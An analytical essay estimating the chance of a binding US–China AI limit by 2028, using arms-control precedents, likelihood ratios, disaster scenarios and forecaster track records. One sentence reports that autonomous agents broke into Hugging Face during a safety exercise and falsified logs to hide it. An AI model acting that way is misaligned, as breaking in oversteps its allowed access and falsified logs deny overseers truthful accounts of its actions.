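All the obvious conditions for lifting limits on AI have problems. A period without serious AI accidents is fairly easy to verify, but it wouldn't prove that larger models were safe, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an accident deliberately. A panel of experts could judge whether the risk had fallen, but its members might weigh job losses against the risk of extinction differently from the governments that appointed them. A jointly run AI project could replace the race between nations, but countries might not want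 to create an institution that could become so powerful.

A member could also withdraw after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice, a shorter period than in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

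A short agreement that is easy to leave would be more acceptable to a government that fears losing the race, but companies could spend its last months preparing to resume training. Open withdrawal is still less dangerous than secret cheating. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a country benefits from cheating because it gains a head start, and a country that announces its withdrawal four months in advance loses much of that head start.

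## How does a forecaster turn precedents into a number, and what should change it?

A forecaster who starts from the arms control record can reasonably give a 6% or 7% chance that the United States and China will sign a binding limit on AI by the end of 2028. The chance that they sign one by then, it takes effect, and both countries keep it for five years is about half that. The dialogue of September 2026 raises these figures only a little. A big enough disaster could raise them more, but is unlikely by the end of 2028.

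### Guest's estimate for Rethink Priorities

Oliver Guest made the fullest published attempt at this kind of forecast in a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group. Guest considered an agreement that would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI with dangerous aims of its own. Inspectors and monitoring features built into chips would check compliance.

Guest thought governments would accept this only after a *risk awareness moment*, when concern about extreme risks is high enough to make measures that require large sacrifices possible, though not certain. The agreement would probably (90%) need such a moment among policymakers in at least one of the two countries, and perhaps (60%) among the public as well. One worried country might be enough, because it could offer concessions to the other on unrelated issues.

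The estimate applies only if policymakers and the public in both countries have reached that point and at least ten full-time specialists are campaigning for the agreement. Under those conditions, Guest gave a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would informally settle what they wanted from China, and a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would follow. Multiplying the two gives 42%, which Guest rounded to 40%. "Serious" means that the parties want an agreement badly enough to reach one eventually, unless a catastrophe comes first.

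The 60% and 70% are Guest's own judgement. Guest looked for data on how often governments conclude the agreements they propose and found nothing usable. More historical evidence supports the estimate of how long the negotiations would take.

| Past agreements | Weight | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on a major category of nuclear weapons (SALT I, the INF Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 20% | 3.9 years |
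| Nuclear inspection agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Agreements among many countries since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Security agreements among many countries since 1945, proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. It would be 3.3 years without the IAEA inspection agreements, which arguably should be left out because their durations run from the day a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty until its inspection agreement took effect, while the other durations end at signature. The classes also overlap (SALT I is in two of them), so they provide less independent evidence than five separate classes would, as Guest acknowledges.

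Guest then shortened the estimate to four years, with a 90% range of two to eight, mainly because frightened leaders would negotiate faster. AI tools might also help negotiators find compromises, and specialists could do preparatory work. Two smaller considerations favor a longer estimate: AI is somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and international agreements have become rarer since the Cold War. Guest saw a 70% chance that, within six months of signing, the agreement would be fully in force or governments would mostly be following it anyway.

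Guest did not estimate how likely a risk awareness moment is, how much time would remain between it and a possible catastrophe, or how dangerous the negotiating period would be. The 40% is therefore not a forecast of a treaty and is not comparable to the 9% on Metaculus.

By Guest's numbers, a signed agreement is very unlikely within about two years of the risk awareness moment. Guest pictured the four-year estimate as a roughly lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow negotiations. If four years is the median and 5% of successful negotiations take less than two years, only about 6% take less than 25 months. If the risk awareness moment came in December 2026, with the campaign in place, the chance of a signed agreement would be 40% of 6%, or 2.4%, by the end of 2028 and about 20% by the end of 2030.

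The United States and China are worried enough about AI to talk, but neither seems close to accepting a limit that requires real sacrifice. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that officials explored an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. But in September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. China's foreign ministry had dismissed American technology leaders' calls to pace development as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*.

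### From an annual rate to a deadline

The rest of the calculation needs a precise event, so the question here is whether the United States and China will sign a binding limit on AI development, as either a treaty or an executive agreement, by December 31, 2028.

The arms control record gave two defensible annual rates for such a limit: a low one of 2.0%, from the US–China record alone, and a high one of 4.5%, from three pairs of nuclear rivals. About 2.1 years remain before the deadline, so the starting probability is

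1 − (1 − 0.020)^2.1 ≈ 4.2%, or 1 − (1 − 0.045)^2.1 ≈ 9.2%.

The 2.0% is the rate for a first US–China limit on arms of any kind. If such a limit is as likely to cover missiles as AI, the starting figure for AI should be 1.0%. The calculation below uses the full 2.0%, which is generous.

### How much is a dialogue worth?

A forecaster can use a *likelihood ratio* to work out how far the AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 should move the forecast. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event will not.

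The ratio multiplies the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For example, a forecaster might assume a 90% chance that the two countries would have a dialogue by now if a binding limit is coming by 2028, and a 60% chance if it isn't. The ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A probability of 4.2% is odds of 0.044, and multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.066, or a probability of 6.2%. The same step raises 9.2% to 13.2%.

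The 60% chance of a dialogue without a treaty on the way matters more than the 90% chance with one. Even if a forecaster raised the 90% to 100%, the ratio would be only 1/0.6, or 1.67. Anyone who thinks the September agreement should triple the odds has to believe that the chance of a dialogue was at most one in three without a treaty on the way.

That is hard to believe, because rivals often talk without agreeing to limit anything. American and Chinese officers have met about safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026) reported that they met again in Shanghai in November 2026 to review how their ships and aircraft behave during encounters. Nearly three decades of these talks have produced rules of conduct but no limit on forces. The United States and Russia set up a hotline for cyber incidents in 2013 but never followed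 it with a treaty on cyber weapons. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992 and have notified each other of ballistic missile tests since 2005, but no agreement limits their arsenals.

In other cases, early steps led quickly to negotiations or military limits. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect most tests above a certain size (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing the day after they finished their report, and negotiations on a ban began that October. China, Russia and three Central Asian neighbours moved even faster, signing an agreement on military confidence-building in April 1996 and agreeing to limit their border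 forces a year later.

These cases differ more in what the officials discussed than in whether they met. The Geneva scientists were working out how to verify a ban that both sides had already proposed, and the border talks concerned troops that the parties wanted to withdraw. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the new US–China arrangements would not restrain either country's AI development and have no means of verification or enforcement. According to The Business Times, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls were not on the agenda for the New York AI talks that prepared for the summit. China would probably want access to American chips more than anything else in return for a limit, so those talks left out the most likely bargain.

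The 2024 talks are mixed evidence. People who attended the Geneva meeting that May told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Yet six months later the two presidents made their promise about human control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, called it "a breaking of the seal". The official AI dialogue then lapsed. More than two years after the Geneva meeting, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found the gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing. A disappointing dialogue can still help produce a narrow promise, which is a good reason to expect more such promises.

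A dialogue could make a treaty less likely by satisfying the demand for action. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. A ratio of 1.5 therefore raises the probability of a treaty modestly, and a ratio of 1, which leaves it unchanged, would also be defensible.

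### From signature to a limit that holds

The high starting rate needs to be lowered because all its successes come from Washington and Moscow. Each time, the two had either been negotiating for more than 25 months or could draw on START I. The United States and China have neither advantage on AI, so the calculation halves the odds. The low rate needs no such correction because it already comes from decades without bilateral talks on binding limits.

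A signed limit then has to take effect. Five of the seven nuclear agreements did, so 70% is a reasonable assumption. A treaty with China might do worse in the Senate, but an executive agreement could do better. The last assumption is a 70% chance that neither country withdraws or commits a serious breach in the five years after the limit takes effect. The past rate of withdrawals from arms treaties alone would suggest 80% or more, and the lower figure allows for cheating.

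| Step | Figure | Where it comes from | Starting from 2.0% a year | Starting from 4.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by the end of 2028, before any update | 2.1 years | Past agreements | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| Dialogue of September 2026 | Odds × 1.5 | Assumption | 6.2% | 13.2% |
| No talks on limits under way | Odds × 0.5, high rate only | Assumption | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| The limit takes effect | 70% | Assumption | 4.4% | 5.0% |
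| Both countries keep it for five years | 70% | Assumption | 3.1% | 3.5% |

The two routes give similar estimates partly by luck. A forecaster who cut the odds by a quarter instead of a half on the high route would put the chance of signature at about 10%.

The probability that the limit will be *in force* by the end of 2028 is lower than the 4.4% or 5.0% in the table. The nuclear treaties took a median of ten months to go from signature to entry into force, and at that pace the two presidents would have to sign by about February 2028. That leaves 15 of the 25 months for reaching a signed agreement, which lowers the probability to about 3%. Even 3% is too high, because talks that have not started are more likely to finish late in the period than early.

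The assumptions don't all matter equally. The next table starts from the 2.0% rate and changes one figure at a time.

| Figure | Used above | Range tried | Chance of a limit that both keep for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual rate | 2.0% | 1.0% to 4.5% | 1.5% to 6.5% |
| Likelihood ratio for the dialogue | 1.5 | 1 to 3 | 2.1% to 5.7% |
| Chance of taking effect | 70% | 50% to 90% | 2.2% to 3.9% |
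| Chance of five years' compliance | 70% | 50% to 90% | 2.2% to 3.9% |

The estimate depends most on the choice of past cases, and then on how much to read into the dialogue. Disagreements about the Senate or about cheating change it by about a percentage point either way. It ranges from 0.5%, with the most pessimistic figure at all four steps, to 19%, with the most optimistic figure at all four, so two careful people could be far apart.

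The 70% chance of taking effect applies only if two presidents have already decided that a limit is worth signing. The politics would probably be different by then, so the 70% is not the chance that today's Senate would approve a treaty with China. Forecasters who forget this multiply several pessimistic probabilities based on present conditions, and their final estimate is too low.

### What would a disaster change?

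Many people expect governments to act only after something goes badly wrong, and they usually cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 as the precedent. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Moscow–Washington hotline. On August 5, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on October 10, less than a year after the crisis.

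Fear had a lot to do with this. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that the crisis left Kennedy more devoted to arms control than any other president Seaborg had known, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. But the crisis helped push through a proposal that already existed. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) recounts that negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and that the United States and Britain had formally proposed the partial version in 1961.

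The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a nuclear test ban should allow. In December 1962 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept two or three a year. American officials had treated eight to ten as enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. By July, Khrushchev was refusing even one. Burr and Montford quote his later explanation that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The two sides then agreed within ten days on a ban that needed no inspectors, and continued testing underground for decades.

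A similar shock over AI would therefore favour measures that governments can adopt without admitting inspectors. A cap on training runs is not one of them, at least until both sides trust some system for monitoring chips.

Cuba is also the case people remember. The following table adds other confrontations between nuclear-armed rivals and shows whether the two sides signed a binding limit on weapons or tests within a year.

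| Crisis | What followed within a year | Binding limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, May 1960 | Test ban talks stall | No |
| Berlin, 1961 | Nuclear testing resumes | No |
| Cuba, October 1962 | Hotline and partial test ban | Yes |
| Middle East war and American nuclear alert, October 1973 | Treaty capping the size of underground tests | Yes |
| Soviet forces shoot down a Korean airliner, September 1983 | Soviet delegation leaves missile talks | No |
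| India and Pakistan fight over Kargil, 1999 | Nuclear talks promised that February lapse | No |
| American and Chinese military aircraft collide, April 2001 | No arms talks | No |
| Speaker Pelosi visits Taiwan, August 2022 | China suspends military contacts | No |
| India and Pakistan fight, May 2025 | No arms talks | No |

The U-2 affair harmed the negotiations. Burr and Montford report that by the spring of 1960, negotiators had narrowed their main differences to the number of inspections and the length of a pause in small underground tests. They hoped the leaders would settle both at a summit in Paris that May. The Soviet Union shot down the plane two weeks before the summit, and the leaders lost the chance to settle them there.

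The Taiwan visit led Beijing to suspend a hotline with Washington, the kind of channel that is supposed to help in an emergency. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says that the suspension began in August 2022 and that Beijing agreed to restore the hotline only in November 2023. Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan during the fighting of May 2025, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that nuclear-armed states are responding to growing dangers with more deterrence rather than more cooperation.

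Two of the nine crises were followed by a binding limit within a year, though the 1974 treaty probably owed more to the good relations that had produced SALT I than to the nuclear alert. Both were among the five US–Soviet crises, and two in five is about three times the ordinary annual rate of 13.8% for US–Soviet limits on forces or testing. The share falls to two in seven, or about double the ordinary rate, if we add the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia in 1968, which delayed SALT by more than a year, and of Afghanistan in 1979, which ended the Senate's work on SALT II. Because these are well-known cases and not a proper sample, we can't be more precise than "double or triple" the ordinary rate.

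If an AI disaster were an accident rather than a confrontation, Chernobyl would be a better comparison. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and that September governments adopted a convention requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it. A convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994, and it left enforcement to each country. Covid-19 is a less hopeful example. It killed millions of people, yet governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States stayed out.

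The AI incidents of 2026 have so far followed the Chernobyl pattern on a small scale. VOA reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Such incidents and the alarm over Mythos helped produce a notification channel, but they have not led to a limit.

### Adding the chance of a disaster

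The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031 and an even chance it will come by 2035.

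Multiplying these medians gives a rough 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 7% between now and the end of 2028. (Different readings of the deadline, and of whose forecast to use, give anything from 6% to 8%.)

The forecast for a treaty is then an average of two scenarios. Assume that the chance of a signed limit is 6.2% without a disaster and three times as high, 18.6%, with one. The combined chance is

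0.07 × 18.6% + 0.93 × 6.2% ≈ 7.1%.

The possibility of a disaster adds less than one percentage point. Even if a disaster raised the chance of a signed limit to 50%, the total would be only 9.3%. The actual increase is probably smaller, because the historical rates already include years with crises.

Tripling may also be too generous an assumption for this event, since fifty deaths is the toll of one bad train crash. Panel members most often expected a major harm event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A cyberattack could just as easily turn the two governments against each other, especially if neither could tell whether the other had ordered it. The forecasts from the 2023 Metaculus workshop also suggest that a moderate catastrophe would probably not make a treaty likely.

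A far worse event would presumably have a larger effect, but it is much less likely. The median expert gives a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progresses rapidly, and a 0.08% chance if progress is slow. Some panel members expected smaller warning events to bring protective rules before a catastrophe on that scale.

Disasters matter much more over longer periods. The same calculation, using the experts' estimates, gives about a 31% chance of a major harm event by 2035. If we assume that the chance of a treaty by then is 20% without a disaster and 50% with one, the overall chance is 29%, of which the possibility of a disaster contributes nine points. A forecaster who believes that governments act mainly after accidents should therefore let that belief affect forecasts for 2035, but hardly change those for 2028.

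### What else should move the number

The opening of formal talks on limits should raise the forecast much more than another round of dialogue would. If such talks would have opened by mid-2027 in 75% of the cases that end in a signature by 2028, and in 15% of the rest, the likelihood ratio is 5, and a 6.2% forecast becomes 25%. A higher forecast would be hard to justify, since only three of the seven nuclear agreements came within 25 months of their first talks, and that count excludes talks that failed.

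Domestic rules are another early sign. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the incident channel could work only if each government first had a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. A limit on training would need far more domestic law. If either government began to license or cap large training runs at home, it would have something to offer in negotiations and a way to comply with an agreement.

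Trump has about two years left in office, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes, so he will be president for nearly the whole period to the end of 2028. He says he does not want to slow down, which is a reason to forecast below the base rate. But he puts great weight on personal dealings with Xi and has changed position on AI before, so the forecast shouldn't be far below it.

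The forecast should fall if there have been no talks on limits and no agreement by the end of 2027. The same method, starting from the low rate and keeping the ratio of 1.5 for the dialogue, would then give about 3% for the final year.

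## How accurate have forecasters been on treaties, and are their odds too low?

Forecasters have done reasonably well on agreements between rival governments, but too few questions about such agreements have resolved to show whether odds of 5% or 10% are right. On eight of these questions from 2015 to 2025, their probabilities implied that about four would resolve yes, and four did. Only one of the eight was about AI. Larger sets of forecasts show that betting markets often overprice unlikely political events and that skilled forecasters badly underestimated the pace of AI. Neither finding shows that Metaculus's 9% forecast for a US–China limit on AI is too low.

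### Eight questions that have resolved

Two of the questions, both from the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, concern the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. In *Will Congress pass a resolution disapproving the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action?* (2015), the crowd gave a 91% chance that Congress would not. In *Will the Iranian Parliament approve the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), it gave a 96% chance that parliament would. The crowd was right both times, but negotiators had already finished the deal, so forecasters had to predict only whether legislators would let it through.

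Forecasters did worse on the attempt to revive the deal after the United States left it in 2018. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States return to compliance with the 2015 Iran nuclear* (2020), 257 forecasters put the chance of an American return by the end of 2021 at 56% when the question closed that June. Forecasters gave a 30% chance in Metaculus' *Will the US rejoin the Iran Nuclear Deal before 2023?* The United States never rejoined. On May 15, 2025, 79 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will the United States and Iran announce a new nuclear deal* (2025) gave a 40% chance of a new deal by July 1. Israel attacked Iran four weeks later, and no deal was reached.

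Forecasters did better on the extension of New START. In Metaculus' *Will the New START nuclear arms control agreement be extended or replaced* (2020), they gave a 70% chance of extension or replacement shortly before the question closed in November 2020. Reif and Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*, report that the two governments completed the extension two days before the treaty would have expired.

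In Good Judgment Open's *When will the US and China next sign or announce any agreement* (2025), 25 forecasters estimated when the two countries would next reach an agreement on tariffs or export controls; a joint statement would count. They gave a 51% chance to the earliest of four periods, before July 25, 2025. The agreement came 12 days after the question opened, on June 11.

| Event | Site | Date of reading | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
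|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress lets the Iran deal stand | Good Judgment Open | September 2015 | 91% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Iran's parliament approves the deal | Good Judgment Open | October 2015 | 96% | Yes | 0.00 |
| New START extended or replaced | Metaculus | November 2020 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| US returns to Iran deal by end of 2021 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | June 2021 | 56% | No | 0.31 |
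| US rejoins Iran deal before 2023 | Metaculus | – | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| US and China party to an AI treaty by 2025 | Metaculus | October 2024 | 1% | No | 0.00 |
| New US–Iran nuclear deal by July 2025 | Metaculus | May 2025 | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| Next US–China trade agreement before July 25 | Good Judgment Open | June 2025 | 51% | Yes | 0.24 |

The Brier score for New START is (0.70 − 1)², or 0.09, and for the American return to the Iran deal it is (0.56 − 0)², or 0.31. The average for all eight questions is 0.11, well below the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But three of the questions were easy, and without them (the two on the Iran deal votes and the one on the AI treaty) the average rises to 0.18.

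Forecasters gave the three failed Iran deals an average probability of 42%, so if anything the crowds were too optimistic about difficult negotiations. But two of the three deals came from the same negotiation, and a war ended the talks on the third.

The table leaves out questions that stayed open until the outcome was known, because counting their final forecasts would make the crowds look almost perfectly accurate. For example, the final forecast on Good Judgment Open's *Will the New START treaty be extended by Russia and the U.S* (2021) was 100%, but the question closed on the day the governments completed the extension.

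Forecasting sites also tend to ask about agreements already in the news. Most of the eight questions concerned a finished text or active negotiations, whereas the United States and China have not begun talks on limiting AI. The record is therefore a better guide to how forecasters judge active negotiations than to how they judge an agreement nobody is negotiating.

### How many questions would it take to tell 5% from 15%?

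Forecasters' odds on governments leaving agreements are closer to their odds on an AI treaty. On Metaculus, 255 forecasters gave a 1% chance that Russia would withdraw from the New START arms control treaty in 2022. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 1% chance that another signatory would follow the United States out of the Iran deal before 8 September 2018. Forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 12% chance of a withdrawal from the US–China trade deal of January 2020. None of these withdrawals happened.

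Including the AI treaty, four questions given low odds have resolved "no", which is very little evidence about whether the odds were too low. If the true chance of a "yes" was 5% each time, all four would resolve "no" 81% of the time, and if it was 15%, they would still do so 52% of the time.

| Number of questions | Chance that all resolve no if 5% is correct | If 15% is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 52% |
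| 10 | 60% | 20% |
| 20 | 36% | 4% |

If all 27 questions resolved no, that would favour a probability of 5% over 15% by about 20 to 1. But even if 5% is correct, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the 27 will resolve yes, and each yes favours 15% by 3 to 1.

A realistic test has to allow for some questions resolving yes, and it needs roughly 90 questions to distinguish a 5% probability from a 15% one. If the true probability were 5%, four or five would resolve yes on average, compared with 13 or 14 if it were 15%. Someone who accepted 5% after eight or fewer yeses, and 15% after nine or more, would be wrong about one time in twenty, whichever probability was correct.

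Those 90 questions would also have to be independent, and treaty questions for 2030, 2035 and 2040 are mostly the same question with different deadlines. If the United States and China gave rise to one new, independent question a year, it would take 90 years to collect enough.

Brier scores, where lower is better, can also mislead over short runs. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 and a forecast of 15% scores 0.0225, a difference of 0.02. If it does happen, the 5% forecast scores worse by 0.18, which cancels its advantage from nine events that didn't happen. The more pessimistic forecaster will therefore usually look better for years, regardless of whose odds are more accurate.

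Some low forecasts are never scored because they depend on a condition that isn't met. On Metaculus, 11 people gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did not. Metaculus ruled that the first condition had been met, so it settled the 1% forecast as a no and annulled the 5% forecast.

### Why market prices may be too high

Researchers can test low odds on a much larger scale by pooling market contracts on many subjects. They often find a *favourite–longshot bias*, in which bets on unlikely events earn lower returns than bets on likely ones. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined 46,282 contracts on Kalshi, a federally licensed American prediction market. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. At that rate of loss, an event priced at 5% happens only about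 2% of the time. But the bias was smaller for politics than for most other subjects.

Politics is one of the clearest cases of overpriced longshots on Polymarket. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses data on 588 million trades up to March 2026. Political contracts bought for under 10 cents lost an average of 16% with all contracts weighted equally, and 46% with contracts weighted by the money spent on them. At those rates, an 8-cent contract would be worth about 4 to 7 cents.

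The bias does not appear everywhere. Across all subjects on Polymarket, long shots lost 6% on average when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted every contract equally, but gained 4% when they first grouped related contracts by event. Events with many contracts tended to have worse returns. This matters for AI agreements because Polymarket listed one in May 2026 among many possible results of Trump's trip to Beijing. But we can't use an average to correct the price of a single contract. The AI safety channel contract from that trip fell to 8 cents and then apparently paid out within a week.

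Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that prediction markets were reasonably well calibrated close to the deadline but significantly biased for events further in the future, overpricing unlikely ones.

The reason is that correcting such a price ties up money for little reward. Suppose a contract on an AI treaty costs 10 cents and the true chance is 5%. A trader who bets against the treaty pays 90 cents for a contract worth 95 cents on average, an expected gain of 5.6%. That is an excellent return if the deadline is a month away, but if the deadline is four years away, it comes to about 1.4% a year, less than the trader could probably earn in a savings account. Kalshi and Polymarket have started paying interest on open positions, which should reduce this problem.

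Forecasts are noisier when few people participate. Metaculus' *Will the United States and Iran sign a new agreement* showed a 31.5% chance of a deal before 2029, with a narrow range of 30% to 33%, but only two people had answered. A small group's forecast can be too low as easily as too high, but high figures do more harm because, when most people consider an event unlikely, a surprising 30% attracts more attention than another 3%.

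These problems are good reasons to discount the Manifold prices for AI agreements. They matter less for the 9% on Metaculus, which came from 144 people who were not buying long shots. But those forecasters still wait years for their scores, so they have little incentive to keep revising a distant forecast.

### How superforecasters and experts did on AI

The best evidence that forecasters may be too cautious about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity, debated them in teams and revised their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

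Four of the outcomes concerned AI's performance on hard tests. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
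| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. They submitted their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which partly excuses them. But people who forecast AI treaties today also have to anticipate developments nobody has seen yet.

The participants overestimated progress on two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less by 2024 than it did, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

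Yet individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended current trends. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

On a treaty question, the no-change rule means forecasting no treaty. A crowd forecast of 9% already departs from the status quo, and the tournament results don't suggest that departing further would have improved accuracy on average. This is weaker support for low odds than it seems, because a rule that always predicts no treaty will score well until the year countries reach one.

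It is also unclear how forecasters' underestimates of AI progress should change the odds of a treaty. If AI advances faster than they expect, leaders may become alarmed sooner, as they did over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026. But leaders would also have less time to negotiate, and a cap on computing power would become ineffective sooner. The underestimates are therefore a reason to be less certain about treaty odds, which could be too low or too high.

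Readers also can't settle the matter by trusting whoever scored best. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks. In an earlier summary of the tournament's AI forecasts, Hadshar cautioned that there was limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects such as AI, distant events, or events unlike those of the past. A first US–China limit on AI would involve all three.

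### Slow precedents and sudden decisions

Forecasters who start from nuclear treaties may be assuming that AI diplomacy will move at the same speed. Governments might feel more urgency about AI, which changes every few months, than they did about missiles. But rapid AI progress would more plausibly speed up an informal promise than a verified treaty, because it doesn't make the Senate vote faster or help inspectors develop chip monitors that both sides trust.

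Leaders can also change course abruptly. Good Judgment Open's *Will formal negotiations between Russia and the United States on a new* (2018) resolved no in October 2019, after 17 months without formal nuclear talks. A nearly identical question, Good Judgment Open's *Will formal negotiations between Russia and the United States on an extension* (2020), opened in March 2020 and resolved yes within four months.

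Along with those talks, a change of US president helped save New START. The Trump administration spent 2020 seeking extra conditions, then Biden took office on January 20, 2021, and the two governments completed a simple extension two weeks later. Forecasters expected much of this, because Biden had already won the election when they gave the extension a 70% chance. The extension was also unusually easy to agree on quickly, since the treaty text already existed and extending it didn't require a Senate vote.

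The Metaculus question covers an agreement before 2029, and the next American president takes office on January 20, 2029, so a change of president cannot raise the odds in the same way. Any sudden shift in US policy before the deadline would almost certainly have to come from Trump. That is possible, but less likely than the general observation that leaders sometimes surprise us would suggest.

### How the wording can reverse the answer

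The 1% forecast for an AI treaty by 2025 was accurate. But six weeks before the deadline, Biden and Xi made a significant promise about AI and nuclear weapons, which didn't affect the outcome because it wasn't a treaty. The promise followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

A forecasting question can also resolve no because an agreement comes shortly after the deadline. Good Judgment Open's *Will President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping sign a trade agreement* (2019) resolved no on January 1, 2020. Two weeks later, the United States and China signed their "Phase One" trade deal. Even a later deadline might not have produced a clear yes, because the question named both presidents. Higgins (2020) reported in *Trump expected to claim victory in the China trade war, for now* that the Chinese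 guest at the signing ceremony would be Vice Premier Liu He.

Forecasting questions also differ on whether unfinished agreements count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States and Iran announce a new nuclear deal* excluded frameworks, memorandums and agreements in principle, but accepted a final deal still awaiting a legislature's approval. In a question about the United States rejoining the 2015 deal, Zimmermann would not count an agreement that still needed Senate approval. An AI treaty that Trump and Xi had signed but the Senate had not approved would count under RAND's rule but not under Zimmermann's.

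Questions about leaving a treaty have the same difficulty. Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023, but a question about "withdrawal" would have resolved no because Russia remained a party.

Markets have also paid out on agreements that were weaker than the question suggested. In June 2026 the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end their war. Polymarket had a contract on a "permanent peace deal" by June 15, with more than $120 million traded. The memorandum declared a permanent end to military operations but gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Trump told reporters on June 17 that if he didn't like the result, the United States would resume bombing, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026).

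Polymarket sends such disputes to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, with votes weighted by the number of tokens held. The holders decided that the memorandum was a permanent deal. According to a losing trader's analysis in CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?*, seven holders had just over half the voting power. Critics also argued that nobody had formally signed anything by the deadline.

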